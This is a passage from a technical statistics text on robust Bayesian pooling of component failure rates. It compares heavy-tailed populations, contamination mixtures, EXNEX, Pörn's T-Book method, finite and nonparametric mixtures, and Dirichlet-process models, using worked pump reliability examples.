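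Pericchi and Perez compared the normal with two populations that have heavier tails. Under a double-exponential population, the pull toward the centre rises to a fixed limit as a unit's distance from the centre increases. Under a Cauchy population, which is a Student t with one degree of freedom, the pull rises to a peak and then falls toward zero. Near the centre, both pull slightly harder than the normal. They reported that suitable heavy-tailed models had smaller squared errors than the James–Stein estimator. The 80% prediction intervals from these models also included Clemente's later average, while the normal model's did not.

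The improvement for Clemente is moderate. The Cauchy population, with its centre and scale estimated from the 18 players, gives him a prediction of about 0.312, which closes roughly 40% of the gap between 0.290 and 0.346. Because he had only 45 at-bats, even a very heavy-tailed population still pulls his estimate towards the centre.

The example also relies on hindsight, because Clemente became famous as the exception only after his season confirmed it. Thurman Munson started with the second-lowest average, 0.178, and then hit 0.316, the second-highest in the group. A heavier-tailed population distribution would have left his prediction closer to 0.178 and made it worse. Eighteen players are too few to show how often an extreme start reflects a real difference.

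Pericchi and Perez also showed that using a heavy-tailed population is equivalent to keeping a normal one and giving much more weight to errors on units far from the centre. Suppose an analyst believes the population is normal but multiplies the squared error for each unit by the ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density at the unit's true value. The best estimate is then exactly the posterior mean under the Cauchy population. A safety regulator might therefore reasonably use a heavy-tailed model even without believing that extreme units are common, because mistakes about them are serious.

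### Heavy tails designed for counts

The baseball model treats the transformed averages as normal, which is a poor approximation for units with zero or one failure. Yasuyuki Hamura, Kaoru Irie and Shonosuke Sugasawa worked directly with Poisson counts in *On Global-Local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data* (2022). They gave conditions for tail robustness, which means that the posterior mean leaves a very large count almost unchanged, and proposed priors that meet these conditions exactly or approximately.

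Their approach gives each unit its own scale factor in addition to the scale shared by the group. A simple version shows how this works. Let λ follow a gamma distribution with shape α, and let its scale vary between units according to an inverse-gamma distribution with shape c. The population density of λ then falls like 1/λ^(1+c) at high rates, and the pull is

p(λ) = (α + c) λ/(λ + b) − α

where b is the scale of the inverse-gamma distribution. At very high rates the pull levels off at c failures. With c = 2, a very bad unit with 20 failures is treated roughly as if it had 18, however short its exposure. At very low rates the population adds close to α failures, as an ordinary gamma does. This population is therefore heavy-tailed only on the side where underestimating a rate is dangerous.

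### The costs of a heavy tail

The analyst has to choose n, and the data rarely help. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh treated it as a setting to adjust and doubted that anyone could estimate it accurately from scanty data. Even with every true rate known, about two-thirds of ten-unit groups from a log-Student population with n = 4 would contain no unit more than 3τ from the centre. Such a group looks much like one from a log-normal population. The choice nonetheless has a large effect on the unit of most concern. For four failures in four years, the estimates are:

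| Degrees of freedom, n | Estimate (per year) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| Log-normal | 0.27 |

An analyst who reports one of these numbers should also report the others, because the other units' records give almost no basis for choosing among them.

The mean of a log-Student population is infinite for every finite n, because the rate grows exponentially with θ while the density falls only as a power of it. A new unit with no exposure therefore has an infinite mean, although a unit with some exposure has a finite posterior mean. Moment matching on the raw rates also fails, because it needs a finite mean and variance. The usual remedy is to cut the population off at some maximum rate. In the running example with n = 4, the mean for a new unit is 0.13 failures a year with a maximum of 10, 0.14 with a maximum of 100, and 0.18 with a maximum of 1,000. The mean is thus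 not very sensitive to the choice of a sensible limit, and the median, 0.08, hardly depends on it, but the analyst should state the limit used.

The log-Student distribution is symmetrical on the log scale, so it weakens pooling for unusually low rates as well as high ones. This suits a unit with a long and truly excellent record, but if a plant fails to report its failures, the model would leave its low rate largely uncorrected. In a safety analysis, a population distribution with a heavy upper tail and a light lower tail is usually the better choice.

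## Mixtures with a separate component for outlying units

A contamination model assumes that each unit's true failure rate comes from the main population with probability 1 − ε and from a second, much broader distribution with probability ε. A log-Student t population also allows extreme rates, but it does not separate ordinary units from outlying ones. The contamination model estimates each unit's failure rate and the probability that the unit is outlying.

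### How the update works

Suppose the main population is a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, and the broad component is a gamma with shape a and rate b. The density of the whole population is

g(λ) = (1 − ε) × Gamma(λ; α, β) + ε × Gamma(λ; a, b)

The analyst multiplies this by the Poisson probability of the unit's record. Each gamma density then turns into its usual posterior, multiplied by a constant. That constant is the probability that the component gave to the observed count before anyone saw it, which is the negative binomial formula from the predictive tail test. Write f₀ for this probability under the main population and f₁ for the same probability under the broad component. The posterior probability that the unit is outlying is

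p = ε f₁ / [(1 − ε) f₀ + ε f₁]

In terms of odds, the record multiplies the prior odds, ε/(1 − ε), by the ratio f₁/f₀. The pooled estimate averages the two components' estimates, using p as the weight:

pooled estimate = (1 − p) × (x + α)/(T + β) + p × (x + a)/(T + b)

Unlike the population weight in the ordinary gamma-Poisson model, the pull toward the main population now depends on the number of failures, because p rises as that number becomes less likely under the main population.

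### The running example

In this example, the main population again has α = 2 and β = 20, ε is 0.05, and the broad component is a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and rate 0.5. The broad component has a mean of 1 failure a year, and 90% of its rates lie between 0.004 and 3.8.

For two failures in two years, f₀ is 0.0205 and f₁ is 0.107, so the record is 5.2 times as probable under the broad component. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 5.2 gives odds of 0.28, or a 22% probability that the unit belongs to the broad component. The main component's estimate is 0.18 failures a year and the broad component's is 1.00, so the pooled estimate is 0.78 × 0.18 + 0.22 × 1.00 = 0.36.

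The next table follows the outlying unit as it fails once a year.

| Years (and failures) | f₁/f₀ | Probability of being outlying | Estimate, gamma only | Estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 22% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 11 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 21 | 53% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 37 | 66% | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 285 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The mixture estimate passes half the true rate in the third year, whereas the estimate from the gamma alone takes 16 years. The mixture's upper 95% limit improves sooner than its estimate. After two failures in two years, the limit is about 1.4 failures a year, above the true rate, compared with 0.35 for the gamma alone.

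With no failures in two years, a unit's probability of being outlying drops from 5% to 2.8%, and its estimate is 0.094 a year instead of 0.091. The effect is small because two years without a failure are only weak evidence against a high rate, and many of the rates in the broad component are low.

The estimate of 0.36 after two failures averages two very different possibilities, so an inspector would learn more from the estimate under each component and the probability that the unit belongs to it.

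### Costs and gains across the group

The mixture also raises the estimates of ordinary units that happened to fail more often than expected. The table repeats the earlier comparison for 29 ordinary units and one outlying unit with a true rate of 1, and adds the mixture.

| Expected squared error | Raw rates | Gamma only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years: average ordinary unit | 0.050 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
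| Two years: outlying unit | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Two years: all 30 units | 1.95 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Ten years: average ordinary unit | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 |
| Ten years: outlying unit | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Ten years: all 30 units | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

At two years, the mixture barely reduces the total error, because it lowers the error for the outlying unit but raises it for the others. At ten years, the gain is large, and the mixture is clearly better than either the raw rates or the gamma alone.

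These figures somewhat overstate how well the mixture performs, because the true share of outlying units, one in thirty, is close to the assumed 5%, and the mean of the broad component equals the outlying unit's true rate.

### How wide the broad component should be

An extremely wide broad component makes the mixture worse at accommodating outlying units, although it may seem a natural choice because their rates are unknown in advance. In the table, ε stays at 0.05 and only the broad component changes.

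| Broad component (shape, rate) | Mean | Two failures in two years: probability and estimate | Four failures in four years: probability and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 1 | 33%, 0.45 | 68%, 0.76 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 22%, 0.36 | 53%, 0.65 |
| 0.5, 0.05 | 10 | 13%, 0.31 | 36%, 0.56 |
| 0.5, 0.005 | 100 | 4.6%, 0.23 | 16%, 0.39 |
| 0.5, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1.5%, 0.20 | 6%, 0.30 |

If the outlying component has a mean of 100, two failures in two years lower the probability that the unit is outlying from 5% to 4.6%. Most units from that component would have failed dozens or hundreds of times by then, so two failures are more typical of an ordinary unit. A wider component spreads its probability over more counts and leaves less for any particular one. Rates between 0.2 and 3 a year, which could easily produce two failures in two years, make up 57% of the component with mean 1 but only 10% of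 the one with mean 100.

In a mixture, a vague prior for the outlying component reduces f₁ directly, whereas a vague prior for a single unit's rate usually does little harm because the data soon dominate it. If the component were completely flat over all positive rates, its total probability would not be finite and f₁ would have no definite value. The analyst therefore has to specify roughly how badly an outlying unit might perform.

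For a gamma component with a given shape, f₁ is highest when the component's mean equals the unit's raw rate. The running example meets this condition exactly, so with a = 0.5 no other b would make the outlying unit easier to identify.

### Contaminated priors

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how much conclusions can change when the analyst does not commit to one broad component. They wrote the prior as (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where π₀ is the analyst's elicited prior, q is the contamination, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible. In a pooled analysis, ε is also the share of units that do not belong to the main population.

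Berger and Berliner considered three classes of contaminating distribution q: every possible q, those that are symmetric with a single peak, and those that leave the whole prior with a single peak. For such classes, they examined the range of posterior probabilities as q varies. They also considered choosing the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable, which they called the Type-II maximum likelihood prior.

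In the running example, the widest class still limits the probability that a unit is outlying. The value f₁ averages the Poisson probability over the rates in q, so it cannot exceed the Poisson probability at the unit's raw rate, which is 0.27 for two failures in two years. With ε = 0.05, the probability that this unit is outlying is then at most 41%, whatever the broad component looks like. For four failures in four years, that probability is at most 79%.

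The pooled estimate for two failures in two years can lie anywhere from 0.18 to 0.69, depending on q. An analyst who accepts ε = 0.05 but knows nothing about how outlying units behave cannot justify a narrower range. The Type-II prior would put all the contamination at the raw rate, which too strongly favours the suspicion that the unit is outlying. Requiring a single peak excludes such extreme choices, but it may not suit machinery, where defective units can form a separate cluster.

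### Pörn's method and the Nordic T-Book

The T-Book is a handbook of component failure rates for Nordic nuclear plants. Olsson, Persson Sunde and Gudmundsson (2014) report in *Component Reliability in the T-Book* that the first edition, in 1982, used data from 21 reactor-years of operation, and the seventh, in 2010, used data from 378. The rates come from a two-stage Bayesian method developed by Pörn.

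Bunea (2003), in *Mathematical Models for Reliability Data*, describes Pörn's population as a single gamma distribution with uncertain α and β and no broad component for outlying units. The prior on α and β has two independent parts. One is proportional to 1/ν, where ν = 1/√α is the population's standard deviation divided by its mean. The other is proportional to 1/√(μ′(1 + μ′)), where μ′ = Tα/β is the expected number of failures in time T.

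Averaging over α and β gives a population with heavier tails than any single gamma distribution. But all the units share the same α and β, so an outlying unit still widens the population for the rest. A contamination model gives each unit its own probability of being outlying, so the analyst can partly discount one record without reinterpreting the others.

The main technical objection to Pörn's method is that its prior on the hyperparameters is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. Bunea warned that such a prior does not always give a proper posterior. The difficulty arises when α and β are both very large, because the population then shrinks to one common rate and increasing them further hardly changes the probability of the data. The analyst has to cut off the range of α and β, and the result can depend on the cutoff.

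Bunea and colleagues reported that different cut-offs could change the median and the upper 95% point by a factor of up to five. The choice among standard vague priors mattered less in their calculations. For one data set of 12 plants, three such priors, including Pörn's, gave medians between 81 and 86 failures per million hours. For a data set of only three plants, though, they calculated a lower 5% point of 37 failures per million hours, while the German ZEDB software, with a different cut-off, gave 121.

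They overstated the problem when they wrote that the likelihood for α and β has no maximum. They illustrated this with the 12-plant data, but those counts vary much more than Poisson noise would produce, and the likelihood peaks near α = 0.96 and β = 15,000 hours. Their calculation stopped at β = 5,000 hours, so it excluded the best-fitting values, which probably accounts for part of their disagreement with ZEDB on that data set. The objection to an improper prior still stands, and it is most serious when the counts vary little more than Poisson noise would produce.

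Olsson and colleagues considered the two-stage method particularly appropriate for very sparse data, but noted the more practical objection that it is somewhat non-transparent. In their own project, they instead sorted pumps into narrower groups by plant type, pump type, liquid pumped, operating mode, flow and pressure, then tested whether the pumps in each group had a common failure rate. All but 1.5% of the new groups passed, and Olsson and colleagues recommended pooling the data completely within most of them.

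Better grouping is a good response to known differences between pumps, but the homogeneity test gives much weaker protection against an outlying pump, because it treats a group as homogeneous unless the data show otherwise. In the worked example, four components have run for 100, 100, 100 and 200 time units, and both recorded failures belong to the same 100-unit component. The simulated p-value is 0.119, so the group passes. No other arrangement of the two failures would give a lower p-value, so the test could not have detected an outlying component with so few failures. Complete pooling would then give that component the same rate as the others.

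### The exchangeability-nonexchangeability model

For trials that test one drug in several groups of patients, medical statisticians developed a model closely related to the contamination model. In a basket trial, for example, each basket is a different type of cancer. Each may have only a few patients, so analysts want to pool the response rates, but the drug may work in some cancers and fail in others. Pooling can then make the drug look promising in a cancer where it doesn't work, because it worked in the others.

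Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed the exchangeability-nonexchangeability model, usually shortened to EXNEX. It works with the log-odds of response, θₖ = log[pₖ/(1 − pₖ)], where pₖ is the response rate in basket k:

- with probability πₖ, θₖ comes from a normal population with mean μ and variance σ², which the exchangeable baskets share
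- with probability 1 − πₖ, θₖ comes from the basket's own normal prior, with mean mₖ and variance vₖ

The analyst estimates μ and σ from the data but fixes mₖ, vₖ and πₖ in advance. In the notation used for failure rates, 1 − πₖ is ε. Unlike the simple contamination model, EXNEX allows both ε and the separate prior to differ between units. This is useful when the analyst has a known reason to doubt that a particular unit resembles the others. For example, an engineer could give a redesigned pump a 20% prior probability of being outlying and leave the familiar pump models at 2%.

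The separate prior has to be chosen as carefully as the broad component above. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) describes basing it on a plausible guess for the basket's true response rate. If vₖ is very large instead, the separate prior gives low probability to every moderate result, and an unusual basket will tend to stay in the shared population.

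According to the same paper, the harder problem is that there is often little or no information before a trial about whether the baskets are exchangeable. A 50% prior probability has strong consequences, though it may look neutral. In the running example, ε = 0.5 would give a unit with two failures in two years an 84% probability of being outlying and an estimated rate of 0.87 failures a year. Even a unit with no failures would have a 35% probability of being outlying. Such a prior might be reasonable for different cancers, but using it for thirty pumps of one design would mean assuming that about half of them are outlying.

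Later work has also questioned whether EXNEX needs to be so elaborate. *A Bayesian Basket Trial Design Using Local Power Prior* (2023) proposed a method that sets how much information each pair of baskets shares. It reported high rates of detecting effective treatments and acceptable false-positive rates, particularly in comparison with "more complex methods like EXNEX". The authors were testing their own method and chose EXNEX as the comparison because earlier studies had found it performed about as well as various newer methods. Their results are a reason to consider a simpler method, but they do not show that EXNEX handles outlying baskets badly.

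Other models have more components. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026), which is about finding the best dose, uses three. A group of patients can share the whole dose-response curve with the other groups, share the curve's shape but have its own baseline, or share nothing. The second option would also make sense for machinery. A pump may fail more often than other pumps at every temperature, while its failure rate rises with heat in the same way as theirs. An analyst could then pool the effect of temperature without pooling the baseline rate.

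### Why a few units cannot determine ε

The choice of ε matters most when a unit's record is short. With the original broad component (shape 0.5, rate 0.5), the probability of being outlying and the estimated rate are:

| ε | Two failures in two years | Four failures in four years | Ten failures in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5%, 0.19 | 2%, 0.27 | 22%, 0.53 |
| 1% | 5%, 0.22 | 18%, 0.38 | 74%, 0.85 |
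| 5% | 22%, 0.36 | 53%, 0.65 | 94%, 0.96 |
| 10% | 37%, 0.48 | 70%, 0.78 | 97%, 0.98 |

The unit is more likely to be outlying than ordinary when f₁/f₀ exceeds (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for ε = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. After ten years f₁/f₀ is 285, so an analyst who starts with ε at 5% or 1% will conclude that the unit is probably outlying, but one who starts at 0.1% will still think it is probably ordinary.

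ε is hard to estimate from a small group because outlying units are rare. Even if an inspection had shown that exactly one of 30 units was outlying, the 95% confidence interval for ε would run from about 0.1% to 17%. If none were outlying, ε could still be as high as 9.5%. In practice the analyst does not know which units are outlying, so the uncertainty is greater.

Bunea made a similar point about hyperparameters in general. Even if the rate of every plant were known exactly, ten plants would narrow a typical confidence band for β by a factor of only about 3.3. The problem is worse for ε, because most units provide almost no information about the rare kind.

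When α and β are also unknown, it may not even be possible to tell from the records whether a broad component exists. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) described a way to fit contaminated models to normally distributed data. It alternates between drawing values for the model's parameters as if the outliers were known and computing each observation's probability of being an outlier as if the parameters were known. If this method were applied to failure rates, a bad unit would affect α and β only in rounds in which it was classed as ordinary.

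That approach works only if the records can separate the two kinds of unit, and in the earlier group of ten they cannot. Nine of its units have between zero and four failures in ten years, and the tenth has ten. An analyst could explain the tenth unit with either a broad component or a wider gamma population. If the analyst refits α and β by maximum likelihood at each value of ε, the maximized likelihood changes by only about a fifth between ε = 0 and ε = 30%, which is too little to exclude any value in that range. Yet the population weight for the ordinary units varies from 0.23 to 0.7 or more over the same range.

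At ε = 5%, the best fit is still a wide gamma. The population weight rises only from 0.23 to about 0.25, and the unit with ten failures has just a 16% probability of being outlying. The broad component hardly helps because that unit has already widened the fitted main population. It helps much more when there are more ordinary units. With three copies of the nine ordinary records and the same unit with ten failures, that unit's probability of being outlying rises to about 70%, and the population weight is about 0.53, compared with 0.37 for a gamma alone and 0.63 for the ordinary units by themselves.

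A contamination model therefore works best when the main population is estimated from many units or from good outside evidence. In a group of ten, the analyst can fit the main population without the suspect unit, or use a prior that keeps α and β within a realistic range. The analyst should report either choice with the result, since it may affect the estimate as much as ε does.

Records from other groups are the best source for ε. If engineers had inspected 300 similar pumps and found six with a serious hidden defect, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. Without such records, ε is a judgement, and the analyst should state the value used and repeat the calculation for other values, perhaps from 1% to 10%. For a unit with two failures in two years, the estimated rate rises from 0.22 to 0.48 failures a year over that range. If the operator would shut the unit down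 at 0.3, the decision depends on ε, which the group's records cannot supply, and inspecting the unit is likely to be more useful than refining the model.

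## Populations with several groups or no fixed shape

A contamination model treats units outside the main population as rare, with scattered rates. But sometimes the apparent outliers are a second group with its own typical rate. The analyst may know what separates the groups, or may have only the failure counts.

### The Farley 1 pumps

The ten pump systems at the Farley 1 nuclear plant are the standard example of a known difference between groups. The table gives rates in failures per thousand hours. The last two columns are pooled estimates from gamma populations fitted by maximum likelihood, the first to all ten systems and the second to each of the two kinds of system separately.

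| System | Operation | Failures | Thousand hours | Raw rate | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continuous | 5 | 94.3 | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| 2 | Intermittent or standby | 1 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Continuous | 5 | 62.9 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 4 | Continuous | 14 | 125.8 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | Intermittent or standby | 3 | 5.2 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
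| 6 | Continuous | 19 | 31.4 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Intermittent or standby | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| 8 | Intermittent or standby | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| 9 | Intermittent or standby | 4 | 2.1 | 1.91 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 10 | Intermittent or standby | 22 | 10.5 | 2.10 | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh first fitted one population to all ten systems and found a very large spread. With a gamma population, the estimated standard deviation of the true rates was 110% of their mean. When they fitted the two kinds of system separately, the estimates were more consistent, and the confidence regions for the centre and spread were smaller and overlapped only partly.

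Splitting the pumps into two populations matters most for a pump with no record. With one population, the mean for a new pump is 0.65 failures per thousand hours, whereas with two it is 0.20 if the pump runs continuously and 1.07 if it does not.

Operating mode explains less of the spread than this account suggests. Within each group the standard deviation is still almost 90% of the mean. System 2 has a lower failure rate than three of the four continuous systems, although Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh described the rates of the six non-continuous systems as consistently higher. System 6 looks like an outlier among the continuous systems, with 19 failures where the combined rate of the other three predicts 2.7. A likelihood-ratio test of one gamma population against two gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is weak support for two populations, and it is based on only ten systems.

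Grouping units by their raw rates makes the units in each group agree more closely, even when they all come from one population. Cutting a single normal population at its middle, for example, leaves each half with 36% of the original variance. Splitting the ten systems this way, with 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 10 in the other, raises the log-likelihood by 9.7, compared with 2.4 for a split by operating mode. The four low systems then agree so well that the best fit gives them a single common rate. Gaver also warned that choosing units by their rates can bias the population estimates.

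Operating mode is a legitimate way to group pumps because an engineer can determine it without seeing the failure counts. But Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh looked for an explanation only after noticing the spread, and an analyst who tries enough characteristics will eventually find one that seems to explain it. Pumps at a second plant would provide a fair test of the grouping. Not all later analyses group the pumps this way. Mamba's *Pumps*, a worked example for a statistics package, fits one gamma population to all ten systems.

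### Mixtures with unknown membership

If the analyst suspects several groups but does not know which unit belongs to which, a finite mixture can estimate the groups and the memberships together. With K groups, the likelihood for N units is

L = ∏ᵢ [w₁ f₁(xᵢ) + … + w_K f_K(xᵢ)]

Here wₖ is the share of units in group k, and fₖ(xᵢ) is the probability that group k gives to unit i's failure count. This probability is Poisson if all units in a group have the same rate, or negative binomial if each group has its own gamma population. The posterior probability that unit i belongs to group k is

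wₖ fₖ(xᵢ) / [w₁ f₁(xᵢ) + … + w_K f_K(xᵢ)]

The usual fitting method alternates between the two formulas. It calculates each unit's membership probabilities from the current rates and shares, then re-estimates the rates and shares using those probabilities as weights.

Adding a group never lowers the maximized likelihood, so the analyst needs a penalty for complexity. The standard likelihood-ratio test does not work because a group with zero weight can have any rate without affecting the fit. A common alternative is to choose the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 log L + p log N for a model with p free parameters.

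The next table applies this to the earlier ten units, which had ten years of exposure each and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 failures. In the two mixtures, all units within a group have the same rate.

| | One gamma | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with no failures (per year) | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.063 |
| One failure | 0.12 | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| Two failures | 0.20 | 0.092 | 0.14 |
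| Four failures | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Ten failures | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Log-likelihood | −18.4 | −17.9 | −17.5 |
| BIC | 41.3 | 42.6 | 46.6 |

A single gamma population has a slightly better BIC than two groups, but the difference of 1.3 is too small to choose between them. The choice greatly affects the estimate for the unit with four failures. The two-group fit has rates of 0.07 and 0.73 a year, and gives this unit a 77% chance of belonging to the group with the higher rate. Its estimate is therefore 0.58 a year, well above its raw rate of 0.4. Under the other two models, its estimate is below 0.4.

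Doubling the number of units to twenty, with the same pattern of failures, would still slightly favor the single gamma over the two-group model. The comparison would favor two groups only at about forty units. Longer records would also help, because they separate the raw rates of units whose true rates differ.

A mixture also groups units by failure rate alone, so its groups may have no physical meaning. A Poisson mixture fitted to the Farley pumps has three rates, about 0.08, 0.63 and 2.0 failures per thousand hours. It places system 2, which did not run continuously, in the lowest group with three systems that did. It almost certainly excludes system 6, the fourth continuous system, from that group. An analyst with only the failure counts would not have discovered operating mode from these groups.

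### The best-fitting population of any shape

The analyst can avoid choosing K by searching all possible population distributions for the one that makes the observed counts most probable. That distribution is the nonparametric maximum-likelihood estimate, which Nan Laird studied in a 1978 paper. Although the search includes smooth curves, the result is always a short list of rates, each with a probability.

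In *Optimal empirical Bayes estimation for the Poisson model via minimum-distance methods*, Jana, Polyanskiy and Wu (2022) prove this for units with equal exposures, along with similar results for other measures of fit. The best-fitting population is unique and has no more points than there are distinct failure counts in the data. All its points lie between the lowest and highest raw rates.

The ten-unit example has five distinct counts, and the three-group fit in the table is the best-fitting population of any shape. It puts 70% of its probability on a rate of about 0.06 a year, 19% on 0.25 and 11% on 0.94. One of these rates is fitted almost entirely to the outlying unit, which barely affects the others. The estimate for a unit with no failures is 0.063, the same as the gamma model gives without the outlying unit.

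The middle point is much less trustworthy because it depends mainly on one unit that failed four times. If that unit had failed twice, the middle point would disappear and the best fit would have just two rates, about 0.08 and 1.0.

This approach avoids the erratic jumps that Herbert Robbins's older shape-free formula produced for the motor policyholders. Robbins's formula directly uses the number of drivers with each count. Jana and colleagues first estimate a population and then apply Bayes' rule, which guarantees that a unit with more failures gets a higher estimate than one with fewer.

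They also tested the method on 745 ice hockey players, using goals in one season to predict goals in the next. The root mean squared error was 6.05 goals, compared with 8.62 for an estimator designed for the worst possible population. Two other ways of measuring fit did equally well. The comparison is a weak test here because an analyst would more naturally choose between this method and one that assumes a gamma population.

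Their theoretical guarantee is also for large groups. For populations whose upper tails fall at least exponentially, they show that the extra squared error from estimating the population is at most a constant times (log n)³/n, where n is the number of units. This expression rises until n is about 20, so the bound gives no reason to expect a small extra error in a group of ten.

In safety work, the discrete population has the further drawback that it gives zero probability to any rate above its highest point, which implies that no new unit can be worse than the worst one on record. The problem is more serious if the analyst leaves out the unit of interest when fitting the population, as Jana and colleagues do. In the ten-unit example, the population fitted to the other nine units has a highest rate of about 0.26 a year. The estimate for the unit with ten failures would then be about 0.26,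 far below its raw rate of 1 and below the 0.43 from a gamma population fitted to the same nine units by maximum likelihood.

### Dirichlet-process populations

A Dirichlet process is a prior distribution over population distributions. It lets a Bayesian analyst average over different numbers of groups instead of fixing the number in advance. The analyst chooses a base distribution, from which the groups' rates come, and a concentration parameter, M, which controls how readily new groups form.

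The process implies a simple clustering rule. Suppose there are n units and the analyst has provisionally assigned all but one of them to groups. Before considering its record, the remaining unit joins an existing group of nₖ units with probability

nₖ / (M + n − 1)

and starts a new group, with a new rate from the base distribution, with probability

M / (M + n − 1)

The analyst then multiplies each group's probability by the chance that the group would produce the unit's record, and rescales the results so they add to 1. Repeating this many times for every unit gives a range of plausible groupings. *Gibbs Sampling Methods for Stick-Breaking Priors* describes simulation methods of this type, called Pólya urn samplers. Escobar (1994), in *Estimating Normal Means With a Dirichlet Process Prior*, used the same kind of prior to estimate the averages of many normal distributions at once.

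Suppose nine units share one rate and have nine failures in 90 years between them. Let M be 1, and let the base distribution be the broad component from the contamination model, a gamma with shape 0.5 and rate 0.5. A tenth unit with ten failures in ten years then has a 99.9% probability of forming its own group. If the tenth unit instead has two failures in two years, the probability is 39% with M = 1 and 6% with M = 0.1.

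So M has much the same role as ε in a contamination model, and a small group provides little information about either. Before any data are observed, the expected number of groups among ten units is 2.9 if M = 1 and 1.3 if M = 0.1. The main advantage over a single broad component is that outlying units can share a group. If two pumps have the same hidden defect, each one's record helps to estimate the other's rate.

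Krnjajić, Kottas and Draper compared Dirichlet-process models with ordinary Poisson models in simulations of a two-group randomized trial, and reported that the Dirichlet-process models, which are more flexible, adapted well to the data. This is encouraging for estimating the general shape of a population, but the simulations did not test whether the models can detect one bad unit among ten.

### A two-stage model with fixed cells

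Bunea and colleagues proposed a simpler model for nuclear plants in their 2003 paper on the Dirichlet distribution. The analyst divides the range of possible failure rates into k intervals, or cells, and assumes a flat density within each. The k cell probabilities are unknown and have a uniform prior.

The model has an exact solution. Suppose the analyst knew which cell each of the n other plants belonged to, with rⱼ of them in cell j. Before its own record, the plant of interest would belong to cell j with probability

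(rⱼ + 1) / (n + k)

Since each plant's cell is unknown, the calculation sums over every way of assigning the other plants to cells, weighting each by how well it fits the records. With n plants and k cells there are kⁿ assignments, about a million for ten plants and four cells. Bunea and colleagues suggested using no more than about four cells for 10 to 15 plants, so that the data could outweigh the prior.

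They compared the model with Vaurio's moment-matching method in four extreme cases, each with one plant of interest and five others. The estimates below are in failures per exposure period, so the plant's raw rate is its failure count.

| Hours at each plant | Failures at the plant of interest | Failures at each other plant | Dirichlet model | Vaurio's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
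| 10,000 | 0 | 5 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 5.61 | 4.87 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 1.41 | 0.58 |

When the plant of interest is the one with the high failure rate, both methods still give it a high estimate. The Dirichlet model's estimate is even slightly above the plant's raw rate, although the other five plants have clean records. Those plants affect only the probabilities of the cells and do not pull the estimate toward their own rates within a cell.

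When the plant of interest has a much better record than the others, Vaurio's estimate is less than half the Dirichlet estimate. Bunea and colleagues concluded that Vaurio's method was not cautious enough in this case.

The table is poor evidence for that conclusion. Vaurio's published estimates imply a population variance of about 26, but the sample variance of the six counts is 4.2. The moment equations used earlier give an estimate of about 4.2 failures in all four cases. The low figure of 0.58 therefore depends on how Vaurio's method estimates the variance and does not apply to moment matching in general.

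The Dirichlet estimates depend just as heavily on the cells. The 1,000-hour cases have the same failure counts as the 10,000-hour cases, and Vaurio's estimates do not change between them. The Dirichlet estimates change because Bunea and colleagues raised the top boundary tenfold to match the higher hourly rates but left the inner boundaries unchanged.

The treatment of cell widths matters even more. In the last case, the published median and upper limit match a calculation that does not divide each cell's probability by its width. The top cell covers 95% of the range, so it starts with far more weight than the others. Spreading each cell's probability evenly across its width reduces the estimate from 1.41 to about 0.26, which is below Vaurio's. In the 10,000-hour case, the estimate falls from 1.30 to about 0.38. These changes reverse the comparison between the two methods.

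Bunea and colleagues acknowledged that the model was somewhat sensitive to the number of cells and their boundaries, and called for more testing before anyone used it in practice. The cells should matter less as records grow. In another of their examples, four plants with high failure rates raised the estimate for a plant with no failures by 18% when that plant had run for 100 hours, by 5% at 1,000 hours and not at all at 10,000.

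### When flexibility isolates an outlier

A flexible population can isolate an outlying unit only if the unit's record is long enough to rule out the other groups. In the earlier example, ten failures in ten years are enough. A unit from the middle group, with a rate of 0.25 a year, would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of failing ten or more times in that period.

Two failures in two years are not enough to give a unit its own rate in the fitted population. If a unit with this record replaces the ten-failure unit, the best-fitting population of any shape has only two rates, about 0.06 and 0.36 a year. The new unit's estimate is 0.32, close to the 0.29 from a gamma population fitted to the same ten records. It shares the higher rate with the four-failure unit, whose estimate is 0.35. The new unit's true rate might be 1 a year, and the four-failure unit may be an ordinary unit that had bad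 luck, but the model cannot distinguish the two.

Using a flexible method did not remove this problem in the reactor data. For motor-driven pumps, the nonparametric method of Gribok and colleagues was less accurate than the raw rate at a third of plants.

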